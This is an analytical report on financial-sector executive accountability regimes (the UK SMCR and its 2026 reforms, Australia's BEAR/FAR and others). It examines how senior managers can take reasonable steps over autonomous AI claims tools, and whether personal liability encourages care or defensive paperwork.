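Several other countries have adopted accountability regimes, and the consequences for individuals differ. Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) began in 2018 after a series of banking scandals. The Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) replaced it for banks in March 2024 and extended to insurers and pension funds a year later.

| Regime | Started | Deferred pay | What an individual may face |
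|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, SMCR | 2016 | Separate pay rules | Unlimited fine, suspension, conditions, public statement |
| Australia, BEAR | 2018 | Up to 60% of a large bank chief executive's variable pay, for at least four years | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay, but no fine |
| Australia, FAR | 2024 | At least 40% of variable pay, for at least four years, above a minimum amount | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay; a fine only for involvement in the firm's own breach |
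| Ireland, Senior Executive Accountability Regime | 2024 | Not part of the regime | Fine of up to €1 million, disqualification |
| Hong Kong, Manager-In-Charge regime | 2017 | Not part of the regime | Fines and bans under powers that already existed |
| Singapore, Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct | 2021 | No fixed share | No penalty for breaching the guidelines alone |

Ireland's regime is the closest to the British one, with statements of responsibilities, a responsibilities map and a duty to take reasonable steps. Hong Kong's securities regulator requires firms to name a manager in charge of each core function. It created no new offence, but expects this requirement to make its existing powers easier to use. Singapore relies on guidelines, although a firm that ignores them may receive a worse risk assessment from its supervisor.

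Australia enforces executives' duties mainly through their pay. If an executive fails in her duties, her employer must reduce her held-back bonus in proportion to the failure. When the government designed the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR), it considered fining executives for breaching their own duties but dropped the idea.

A bonus reduction can take more money from an executive than a British fine. An executive awarded a bonus of A$1 million has at least A$400,000 at stake for four years, whereas Abarca paid a fine of about a tenth of his annual income five years after the event. But the employer initially decides whether to reduce the bonus, and a board that approved the same project may be reluctant to blame one colleague for it.

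### The 2026 reforms

British firms have complained for years about the cost of the SMCR. In July 2025 the government, the FCA and the PRA set out to halve its administrative burden. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, published on 22 April 2026, responds to 58 submissions and describes the planned legislative changes.

- It would remove the certification regime from statute, including the yearly reassessment, and let the regulators design something lighter.
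- Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators after their own checks, instead of waiting for approval. These managers would have the same duties as the others.
- It would repeal the detailed statutory provisions on Statements of Responsibilities, and the requirements on firms to report breaches of the conduct rules and train staff in them. The regulators could set their own requirements instead.
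- The deadline for the regulators to decide an application would fall from three months to two, which they already aim to meet.

The strongest complaints were about certification. Large firms described thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality. A small minority said that certification sustains a culture of accountability among staff below senior managers, and that smaller firms might let standards slip without a statutory duty. Many respondents were firms that stand to save money, so their broad support for the reforms is unsurprising, and it does not show that the annual checks never stopped an unsuitable person from getting a job.

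The regulators made some changes without legislation. Under the PRA's rules in force since 24 April 2026, a bank has up to six months to submit a revised Statement of Responsibilities after a significant change, but it must update its internal allocation of the regulators' listed responsibilities as soon as practicable. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a temporary replacement can stay for more than 12 weeks if the firm has applied for approval of a permanent one within that time. These changes reduce the number of forms, but the regulator's record of who is responsible for what may now be several months out of date.

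The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. In April 2026 the government had not yet introduced the legislation but promised to do so "as soon as parliamentary time allows". The FCA and PRA plan to consult on a second round of rule changes once a Bill is before Parliament. The package would not change the reasonable-steps test, and the regulator would still have to prove its case.

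## Can a senior manager take reasonable steps over AI that acts by itself?

TSB's chief information officer could have asked the bank's supplier for finished test results, which might have exposed the fault. A manager whose firm uses an AI system to decide insurance claims may ask equally careful questions and learn much less, because even the developer may be unable to explain a particular decision.

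The House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose MPs scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, reported on AI in financial services on 20 January 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the MPs thought the FCA and the PRA were doing too little about the risks. They asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance it expects from senior managers under the SMCR when AI causes harm. Witnesses had told them that some senior managers struggled to assess AI tools because the tools were complex and opaque. The MPs also seem to have heard that fear of personal liability was holding back the use of AI in some areas.

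The regulators told the committee that firms did not need a new senior management function for AI. In many firms the main responsibility will therefore fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. Addleshaw Goddard doubt that this protects other managers. A manager who runs claims handling is responsible for how customers' claims turn out, and probably could not avoid that responsibility by blaming the head of IT.

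There is a good case for the regulators' choice not to create an executive role for AI. That executive would have had to answer for tools in lending, claims and complaints without running any of those departments, and the people who did run them might have stopped asking questions. The drawback is that several managers may share responsibility for one tool. If one approved it, another uses it and a third understands it, each may assume somebody else is monitoring it. Addleshaw Goddard suggest that firms consider recording in their responsibilities maps who answers for AI.

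### Five levels of autonomy

The FCA's board also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (2026) drew on 140 written submissions and sorted uses of AI into five levels by what the human still does. The scale comes from a 2025 paper on AI agents by Feng and colleagues.

| Level | Human's role | Example | How the senior managers regime copes |
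|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who uses AI as a tool | AI summarises product terms | Works |
| 2 | Collaborator, who plans and acts with AI | Person and AI compare savings products | Works |
| 3 | Consultant, who decides after AI recommends | AI drafts a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | Works, but people may need to challenge the output |
| 4 | Approver, who authorises key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval | Oversight becomes harder |
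| 5 | Observer, who monitors AI acting within set limits | AI carries out actions and logs them for review | Under pressure, since meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

The fifth level is what this report calls autonomous AI, and it includes the scan reader that closes files by itself. Some fourth-level systems come close, because a person approves only the key steps.

Mills agreed with most respondents that the regime works for the first three levels. He saw a possible gap at the other two, where the regulator might be unable to identify who was actually responsible for a decision, or the responsible manager might lack meaningful control over it. At the fifth level, he wrote, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". The firm's documents still name a senior manager, but she can do less about what happens in her area. Health & Protection quotes him as saying that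 the framework assumed "decisions made by people, approved by people".

No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change. That is only mildly reassuring, since firms that already know the SMCR have reason to prefer it to new rules on AI. The firms wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, which would also protect their managers. Mills's view of the higher levels of autonomy is largely a forecast. More than half of the firms in an industry survey were piloting or using AI agents, but mostly for limited tasks and under human oversight.

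The third recommendation listed in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks. The review does not bind the FCA.

### The FCA's guidance

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published the guide it had promised, *AI in financial services* (2026), and updated it on 1 December. The guide collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with firms and its AI Lab, which supports firms testing AI. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists the guide's subjects as governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of firms' use of AI and says the FCA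 is already building Mills's recommendations into its work.

The guide therefore met the committee's deadline, but lawyers disagree about how much it helps. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples are most useful to a manager whose own case resembles one of them. A manager who wants to know how many wrong decisions are too many needs a threshold, which regulators seldom give in advance because it would amount to a safe harbour.

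In November the FCA added a page on agentic AI, which takes actions as well as giving answers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. This makes clear who is accountable, but not how much checking is enough.

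Enforcement may clarify some of what reasonable steps require. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on failings it has found in more than 200 firms' use of AI.

### A tool that fails one customer in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard test the regime with a hypothetical. A senior manager approves an AI tool that decides customers' cases in place of staff. In a pilot, the tool worked well and sped up decisions. Advisers had warned her that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limits in the technology that nobody could yet overcome, and the firm put imperfect safeguards in place. After the launch, the average decision takes two days instead of a month. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as they would have had before. In the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

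Addleshaw Goddard see strong arguments that the senior manager is not "personally culpable", a phrase from the FCA's guidance on its conduct rules, but accept that the point is arguable. Under the guidance, culpability depends on whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. She chose the tool deliberately but did not intend the harm, so her case depends on whether her conduct met the reasonable standard.

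The delegation rule is hard to apply to autonomous AI because it requires a senior manager to choose an appropriate "person". This probably matters less for British senior managers than for Australian directors, because the British managers have no statutory defence to lose, and their separate duty to keep their areas under effective control covers software as well as staff.

Suppose the firm is an insurer, and its tool decides 500 claims a week and handles 25 of them badly.

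**The decision to deploy.** Addleshaw Goddard suppose that many customers do materially better than they would have with human staff. Since 95% get the same result as before, the improvement must be mainly speed. Each week, the manager has in effect saved 475 customers about four weeks of waiting each, but 25 others have suffered serious harm. That could be defensible if waiting did serious damage, for example to families who could not repair their homes until the insurer paid, and if staff could quickly correct most of the errors. For ordinary claims, the harm seems to outweigh the time saved, and few insurers would keep a claims handler who got one case in twenty badly wrong.

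The regulator, however, has to judge her by what she knew or ought to have known at the time. She may not have known about the 5% failure rate, but a rate that high is hard to miss. If staff had independently decided 60 randomly chosen pilot cases and compared their results with the tool's, the chance of finding no failures would have been only about 5% (0.95^60). An insurer that found none among several hundred cases probably either did not compare the results or tried the tool only on easy claims.

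Her defence therefore depends on what the pilot measured. If it mainly measured speed, she should have asked about results, especially after the advisers' warning. If it used typical claims, compared results properly and found one failure in 300, she has a strong defence for the launch, even though the tool later did much worse.

**Monitoring.** She also knew from the warning that the tool needed watching after the launch. If staff decide 50 randomly chosen claims again each week without seeing the tool's answer, they have a 92% chance of catching at least one bad failure in the first week. With 10 claims a week, the chance is 40% in the first week and 87% by the end of the fourth. Fifty claims are a tenth of the work the tool took over, so the check is manageable. If she relied on complaints instead, she might wait months, because a customer whose claim the tool wrongly refused may assume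 the refusal was correct.

Having a person approve every decision may be less effective than this sample. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. At five minutes a claim, approving 500 claims a week would take one person more than 40 hours. A reviewer who sees the tool get 19 out of every 20 claims right is also likely to look less and less closely. Staff who decide a claim before they see the tool's answer can't simply agree with it.

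Once the sample turns up failures, the manager's speed matters because each week of delay harms another 25 customers. She could switch the tool off or, if the failures are mostly in one type of claim, return those claims to staff. She would also have to reopen claims the tool had already decided, arrange compensation and tell the regulators.

A firm can switch off its AI only if somebody can take over the work. An insurer that has dismissed its claims handlers may be unable in practice to go back, just as TSB was after its migration weekend. A reasonable manager would plan for this before the launch, perhaps by keeping a smaller team that also does the weekly checks.

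Addleshaw Goddard's conclusion therefore seems right for the launch if the pilot compared results properly. It is much less convincing if the 5% failure rate continued for months, because ordinary sampling would have revealed it in the first few weeks. Either way, the insurer has to put things right for its customers.

### Blame without control

Many people think it unfair to blame someone for what she could not control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this idea to machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that neither can do this for a machine that learns from experience, so holding them responsible would be unjust. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that some of the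 harms they cause are nobody's responsibility.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed when an automated system failed. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, though years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling an aircraft in such conditions.

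In the insurance example, Elish's concern applies most directly to a junior employee who approves 500 decisions a week. When the tool fails, the firm can say that a human approved the claim. The SMCR partly corrects this by directing the regulator's attention to the executive who chose the tool, decided how many reviewers to employ and could have stopped it.

But an executive can be a crumple zone too, because she may have to answer for a system in her area that she has little power to change. Her board may have decided to buy the tool before she took the job, and the supplier may refuse to explain how it works. Her position is close to Mills's description of accountability that is clear but hard to exercise. The PRA's criteria give her some protection, since they take account of how long she has been in the job and what else she could have done.

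Defenders of personal accountability reply that a senior manager answers for deciding to use the tool, setting its limits and supervising it, all of which she controls, rather than for each output. She cannot predict which claims the tool will get wrong, but she can find out that it gets about one in twenty wrong and decide whether that is acceptable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's comparison with an adult who leaves a child with matches rests on similar reasoning.

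This reply answers much of Matthias's argument, which concerns responsibility for the machine's particular actions. It also fits the reasonable-steps test, under which a careful manager is not liable for the 25 bad decisions just because the tool made them.

The SMCR does not close every responsibility gap. Mills cites a 2021 paper in which philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain and answer for what happened, nobody who can account for a public decision to citizens, or nobody who takes responsibility for preventing harm. The SMCR is best suited to the last of these, since it names somebody in advance. It does less for the customer who wants to know why the insurer refused her claim.

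The reply also depends on the manager being able to find out enough to make a sensible decision. Addleshaw Goddard point out that detailed investigation of a supplier's secret, "black box" tool may be unrealistic, and that training and expert advice take time and money. But she can compare the tool's results with those of her staff without seeing inside it, so opacity is less of an excuse than some of the committee's witnesses suggested. Opacity matters more where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right. An insurer can reopen a claim the following week, but a customer may not discover for 20 years that a pension recommendation was bad. A manager who can neither understand the tool nor check its results can still refuse to use it for such decisions.

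### Where the reply runs out

If a supplier updates its model every week, the tool in use may soon differ greatly from the one the manager tested. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, staff would need to check about 300 cases and find no failures. If they did this after every update, they would have to decide 300 of the 500 weekly claims themselves, and the tool would save little work.

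A cheaper method is to keep several hundred old claims with agreed answers and run them through every new version automatically. This would catch a general decline in performance, but not problems with a new type of claim. The manager could also try to negotiate advance notice of updates, or the right to stay on an older version until the firm has tested the new one. The TSB case suggests that a reassuring letter from the supplier would not be enough.

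Whether she gets such terms depends on her firm's bargaining power. Firms told Mills they relied on a core group of mainly American models and a handful of cloud companies. A large bank may be able to insist on conditions, but a small insurer probably has to take what the supplier offers. If the supplier refuses, the small insurer's manager can limit the tool to decisions that staff can easily reverse, or do without it. Regulators may be reluctant to call her unreasonable for using a tool on the same terms as all her competitors, but if they don't, customers are left with whatever standard the supplier chose.

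The Treasury Committee wanted the authorities to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would let regulators directly oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. Some of the scrutiny would then fall on the companies that control the updates. Mills stresses that designation adds to firms' own responsibilities and does not replace them.

Some models keep learning from new data while in use. Mills warns that these models are harder to test and audit, and that firms would need closer monitoring and reliable records of how the system behaved over time. A pilot could not settle whether such a model was safe to leave running, so the manager would depend almost entirely on checking its live decisions.

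Checking a sample of live decisions is a poor way to catch rare errors. If the insurance tool failed badly in one claim in 1,000, a weekly sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of catching a failure each week. On average it would take around 20 weeks to find one, and by then the tool would have harmed about ten customers. A manager could reasonably decide that a larger sample was not worth the cost, especially if her staff had made serious errors more often than the tool.

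Other errors do not show up in individual cases. Suppose the tool pays customers in some postcodes 3% less than customers elsewhere with equally good claims. Each payment is within the range staff would consider fair, so a reviewer who reassessed a claim would see nothing wrong. Someone comparing thousands of payments might notice the pattern, but only if they thought to sort them by postcode. Reviewers also miss errors they would have made themselves, such as accepting a well-forged repair bill.

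If a manager made sensible comparisons and still missed a problem like this, she took reasonable steps and the regulator has no case against her. Personal accountability therefore gives her no reason to prevent errors that no reasonable check would find. Any incentive to prevent them has to come from liability that does not depend on her fault, such as the insurer's obligation to pay what it owes under its policies, or a non-delegable duty where the victim is a patient.

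Mills thinks this area may shrink, because future models may be less opaque and better assurance tools may help managers check them before and after launch. Such tools would also raise the standard expected of managers. Once an insurer can cheaply compare payments across every postcode overnight, a manager who does not make that comparison will find it hard to argue that she took reasonable steps.

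## Why might personal liability produce paperwork instead of care?

A regulator usually asks whether a manager took reasonable steps only after something has gone wrong, and it has to judge from meeting minutes, emails and reports. A manager can therefore protect herself either by making harm less likely or by making her records more convincing.

### A manager's expected loss

Suppose a manager at an insurer is responsible for an AI tool that decides claims. Over a year, personal liability costs her on average

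expected loss = h × i × f × P

where h is the chance that the tool causes serious harm, i is the chance that the regulator then investigates her, f is the chance that it finds she failed to take reasonable steps, and P is the penalty. With invented figures of 4%, 10%, 50% and £1 million, her expected loss is £2,000.

Care, such as weekly checks on the tool's decisions, lowers h, the chance of harm. If the checks halve it, they save her £1,000. A file of risk assessments and signed approvals lowers f, the chance of an adverse finding. If the file cuts f to 10%, it saves her £1,600, although the customers are no safer. Because the four terms multiply, the same checks would then save her only £200, so a convincing file makes care less valuable to her.

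Suppose also that the checks and the file each take £700 worth of her time. The table shows her total expected cost, including that time, under the rule just described and two alternatives.

| What she does | Penalty only | Penalty, plus £200,000 of deferred pay lost after any harm | Penalty only, but investigators test the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £2,000 | £10,000 | £2,000 |
| Checks only | £1,700 | £5,700 | £900 |
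| File only | £1,100 | £9,100 | £2,700 |
| Checks and file | £1,600 | £5,600 | £1,600 |

If an executive's only concern is avoiding a penalty, her easiest choice is to write the paperwork and skip the checks. If paperwork were not an option, she would do the checks.

The model leaves out the executive's conscience, her reputation, and the defence that care itself provides, since weekly checks leave traces in emails and reports. But to save her as much as the file does, the checks would have to cut the chance of an adverse finding from 50% to 20% as well as halve the harm.

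In the second column, she also loses £200,000 of deferred pay whenever harm occurs, whatever is in the file. The checks now save her a further £4,000, so she does them. She still writes the file, but it is barely worth her time. Australia's rule is less strict. An employer there must cut an executive's bonus only if she failed in her duties, and a good file could help her argue that she did not.

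In the third column, investigators run the insurer's controls themselves instead of reading about them. They find against half of the managers who did no checks and a tenth of those who did, whether or not there is a file. So the manager does the checks and skips the file.

Testing has a larger effect if supervisors do it before anything goes wrong, because the 4% then no longer affects the calculation. Suppose they test one manager in ten each year and fine her £50,000 if her controls fail, and that the controls of 80% of careless managers and 10% of careful ones would fail. Taking care then reduces a manager's expected annual fine from £4,000 to £500. This £3,500 saving is more than three times the saving under the threat of a £1 million penalty.

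### Why penalise the individual as well as the firm?

A firm that pays for all the harm it causes already has a reason to make its staff careful, so economists have asked what personal penalties add. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that a firm often cannot punish employees severely enough to make them careful. In their example, an employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which costs him $2,000 in effort. Society would gain $15,000 on average. But the firm can at most withhold his wages of about $32,000. Reducing the chance of losing them by three percentage points is worth just under $1,000 to him, less than the effort, so he takes no care.

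If the state can also fine him $100,000, he stands to lose about $133,000. Care is now worth $4,000 to him, so he takes it. The state can collect more than an employer can because it can jail people who do not pay. The firm must pay him an extra $1,000 for the risk of a fine, but its total cost still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

In that example the state fines the employee after every accident, so keeping a file would not help him. Polinsky and Shavell recommend a negligence rule for employees and strict liability for the firm. An employee who meets the standard of care then avoids the whole penalty, which gives him a stronger incentive to be careful. If every employee meets the standard, the state never has to impose the penalty.

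The reasonable-steps test is a rule of this kind. But Polinsky and Shavell's argument assumes that courts can observe how much care the employee took, and a bank regulator mostly observes documents. If a careless manager can produce the same documents as a careful one, personal liability strengthens the incentive to produce documents rather than the incentive to take care.

Polinsky and Shavell also warn that courts make mistakes. An employee who fears being wrongly found negligent may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. So the insurance manager could reject a tool that makes fewer errors than her staff.

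Kraakman, a Harvard law professor, gave a different reason for personal liability in 1984. As he summarises it in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), making managers liable for ordinary torts mainly protects victims of firms that have too little money to pay, because well-funded firms insure their managers or promise to reimburse them.

That protection weakens the incentive for care. If the insurer reimburses 90% of any penalty, the checks save the manager £100 and the file saves her £160. Neither saving is worth £700 of her time, so she does nothing. Deferred pay would still motivate her if nobody could reimburse it, and Kraakman notes that the law sometimes forbids firms to cover managers for their own misconduct. In Germany, company directors are liable without limit for simple negligence and have to prove that they were diligent. Wagner's *Officers’ and Directors’ Liability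 Under German Law* calls this regime "a Potemkin village" because comprehensive insurance and weak enforcement offset its strictness.

Polinsky and Shavell are less worried about insurance. They would allow it if the employee's liability and the firm's together equal the harm, because the employee and the firm would then bear the cost of any carelessness the insurance caused. That condition fails if many customers never discover that the tool wrongly refused their claims.

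### The danger of looking

Deferred pay that depends only on harm also creates a problem. Kraakman describes an argument by the American legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a firm liable for every offence by its staff may avoid looking for offences, because whatever it finds can be used against it.

The insurance manager could reason in the same way, because weekly checks uncover harm as well as prevent it. Suppose that without checks only half of the harm is discovered. Her expected loss of deferred pay is £4,000 (4% × 50% × £200,000). With checks, the chance of harm falls from 4% to 2%, but all of it is discovered, so her expected loss is still £4,000 and the deferred pay no longer gives her any reason to do the checks.

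*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability with laws that treat a company more leniently if it runs a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. Its composite scheme imposes some liability in every case and more on firms that did not monitor properly. Applied to the manager, it might take £100,000 of her deferred pay for harm that she finds and reports, and £200,000 for harm that others discover. The checks would then halve her expected loss, to £2,000. She would still need records to show that she monitored the tool.

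### Work that others can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why people concentrate on the measured parts of a job. Their main illustration is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. One teacher in South Carolina was caught in 1989 giving her class the answers to improve her rating.

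In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a reward based on measurements of the results. If the burden on her depends only on her total effort, a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The case for rewarding one task therefore weakens as her other tasks become harder to measure. Sometimes it is best to pay only a fixed wage.

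A regulator can easily see whether a risk assessment exists, but not how hard the manager thought about the risk. Paperwork can therefore displace care, because it reduces what she stands to lose, as in the calculation above, and uses up hours she could have spent checking the tool.

One remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An insurer could have software log every version of the tool, every test and every approval, leaving the manager free to study the results. But she would no longer have to explain her decision in writing, and writing the explanation might have changed her mind. The model also implies that each task should be one person's responsibility, which supports naming a single manager for the tool.

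### Answering for the process or the outcome

Psychologists distinguish between holding people accountable for how they decide (process accountability) and for what happens as a result (outcome accountability). The reasonable-steps test is an example of the first, while deferred pay that executives lose after any harm is an example of the second.

In laboratory experiments, process accountability has mostly worked better than outcome accountability, as Lerner and Tetlock found in a 1999 review. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who expect to explain how they decided search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and are less inclined to persist with a failing choice because of what they have already spent on it. Outcome accountability can raise stress without showing people how to do better, and it also punishes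 them for bad luck.

In three experiments where people made judgments from several cues, however, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability consistently improved judgment in simple tasks but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Deciding whether to trust a new AI tool seems more like a complex task.

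Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. Participants in the experiments usually did not know which procedures the evaluator would approve of, so they had to find a method that would survive any reasonable criticism. Employees generally do know, so they can follow the approved procedure, even a poor one, and use it to excuse a bad result. In many of the experiments, participants under process accountability also expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while some of those judged on outcomes were offered only the chance of a bonus.

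Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people believe they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

The British regime meets these criteria only in part. Managers know in advance that they may have to explain their decisions, but an explanation to investigators after a failure is the kind of self-justification Tetlock warns about. Without a safe harbour, a manager also cannot be sure what will satisfy the PRA. The clearer guidance on AI that firms want would be fairer to managers, but it would also specify which documents to produce.

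### What records are good for

Some paperwork is a form of care. A manager who has to write down how often the tool failed in its pilot may discover that nobody counted. A written record also lets a colleague challenge an assumption, an auditor repeat a test, and a successor learn why the firm excluded certain claims.

Records also make punishment more accurate. In the model, cutting the chance of an adverse finding from 50% to 10% is good if the manager was careful, because it protects her from a wrongful finding. Polinsky and Shavell's worry about excessive care then becomes less serious. The problem is files that protect careless managers equally well.

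Suppose instead that the file consists of the results of the checks, so it helps only a manager who did them. Doing the checks and keeping the file together cost £1,600, including her time, compared with £1,700 for the checks alone and £2,000 for doing nothing, so she does both. The file's effect therefore depends on whether a manager could have produced it without doing the checks.

### Defensive medicine

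Doctors have faced personal claims for much longer than bank managers have. Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment, or avoiding risky patients, mainly to prevent lawsuits. *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine* surveyed 210 doctors, and 76% of those in surgical specialties and 67% of the others reported keeping more detailed records to avoid legal problems. About half of each group reported spending more time with patients for the same reason, and nearly 90% reported explaining procedures in more detail, which probably helps patients. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, emergency doctors in Türkiye also listed extra documentation among their most common defensive practices. These are doctors' own accounts of their motives, and they do not show what the same doctors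 would do if nobody could sue them.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies a setting that comes close to showing this. The US military runs a health system for its personnel and their families. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their relatives can. Anyone the system sends to a civilian hospital can sue over negligent treatment there.

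Frakes and Gruber used about 2.45 million hospital records from 2003 to 2013 to measure how much less treatment service members received in military hospitals, where they could not sue, than in civilian hospitals, where they could. They compared this gap with the same gap for patients who could sue in both places, to separate the effect of lawsuits from other differences between the hospitals. They also studied the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed some service members into civilian ones. They found that the intensity of service members' treatment then rose by roughly 3 to 4% relative to that of other patients in the area.

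Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care overall. The difference was 22% for diagnostic tests, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the American economic research organisation that first issued the study. The researchers found no evidence that these patients had more deaths, unplanned readmissions or safety incidents. However, fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. Military doctors are also more likely than others to be on a salary, and service members are healthier than most people.

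This is good evidence that fear of legal claims changes what professionals do, and that much of the extra activity may bring little benefit. But the extra activity was testing, not paperwork, and the study did not find that doctors neglected patients to do it. The result fits Polinsky and Shavell's warning about excessive care better than it fits the model in which paperwork displaces checks. The study does not show whether bankers have responded to personal accountability with care or with paperwork.

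### Telling useful records from defensive ones

An outsider can look for several signs in a firm's records on an AI tool.

| What to look at | Useful record | Defensive record |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Written before the decision, with later changes visible | Written after a complaint or just before an inspection |
| Evidence | Test results that could have been bad, with sample sizes | Statements that somebody was satisfied |
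| Bad news | Unfinished tests, objections and known failures | Little or none |
| Wording | Specific to this tool | Much the same for every tool |
| Readers | Engineers, auditors and successors use it | Only lawyers and regulators open it |
| Effect | Some launches delayed, restricted or cancelled | Every proposal approved unchanged |

Length is a poor guide, as TSB's 972-page memorandum to its board showed.

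The last row is the easiest to count. If one proposed tool in 20 had a serious flaw, the chance that none of 100 proposals had one would be below 1% (0.95^100). So a firm that approved 100 tools without changing any was either very lucky or did not review them properly, unless its staff dropped the bad proposals before the formal review.

Records of bad news are the most revealing sign of whether a manager is taking care, but the law can discourage managers from keeping them. A note that an AI tool was failing on storm damage claims proves that the manager was paying attention, but also that she knew about the problem. If regulators treat such notes mainly as evidence against her, her lawyers will advise her to write fewer of them. Regulators can counter this by giving clear credit to managers who recorded a problem and acted on it promptly.

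Managers can also learn to fake these signs. If a firm knows that its regulator counts changed proposals, it can add an obvious flaw to each one and then remove it. Faking is harder if supervisors check the record against the tool. If the file states that the tool refers every claim above £20,000 to a person, a supervisor can submit 50 test claims above that amount and count how many the tool refers.

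## Did accountability regimes change how banks behave?

British and Australian banks have worked under accountability regimes long enough for researchers to look for signs of greater care and extra paperwork. Researchers have mostly asked people who work under the regimes what changed, and regulators have published how many people they investigated and fined. Neither kind of evidence directly measures the losses and misconduct that the regimes were meant to prevent.

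### The PRA's survey of firms

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of PRA supervisors, interviews with practitioners and advisers, and a questionnaire sent to 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved how financial firms behave, as did 96% of firms.

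But the PRA sent one part of the questionnaire to the senior manager who oversaw the regime's introduction at each firm, and the other to the department that ran it. The 94% are therefore about 110 people whose job was to make the regime work. The questionnaire did not go to traders, branch managers or customers. The firms were also answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself warned against reading the results as "job done". Non-response is a smaller concern, because even if every firm that did not reply had seen no improvement, about 79% of the senior managers invited would still have reported one.

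Senior managers were less positive when the PRA asked about their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, with 83% reporting an improvement and 14% seeing no change.

| Area | Firms reporting a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Handovers between staff | 94% |
| Compliance and ethics training | 85% |
| Clarity of board responsibilities | 79% |
| Culture | 71% |
| Misconduct reporting | 61% |
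| Whistleblowing procedures | 47% |
| Retention of staff | 17% |

The highest scores are for things a firm can organise and write down. Fewer firms saw an effect on areas that depend more on whether staff trust their managers, though some may already have had good whistleblowing procedures. Better handovers are still a gain, because a new manager who receives a written account of unfinished problems can deal with them and can't later say that nobody told her.

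Half of the firms thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk. Some of them partly attributed this to uncertainty about what the regulators expected them to document. The PRA did not ask whether firms were now avoiding good risks or bad ones, so they could be making fewer reckless loans or offering fewer useful products.

About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, an effect that enforcement statistics would not show. In its letters to firms after important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with each of the main risks. A supervisor who wants a weakness fixed then has one person to ask about it, and that person knows the supervisor will follow up.

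The evaluation assessed how the regime was operating, using criteria such as whether firms had allocated responsibilities clearly and whether supervisors used them. By those criteria the regime was doing well in 2020. The evaluation did not measure whether banks lost less money, broke fewer rules or treated customers better.

### What bank staff thought of their leaders

The PRA also cited a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an organisation of banks and building societies. Each year the board asks its members' employees whether senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially if things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019.

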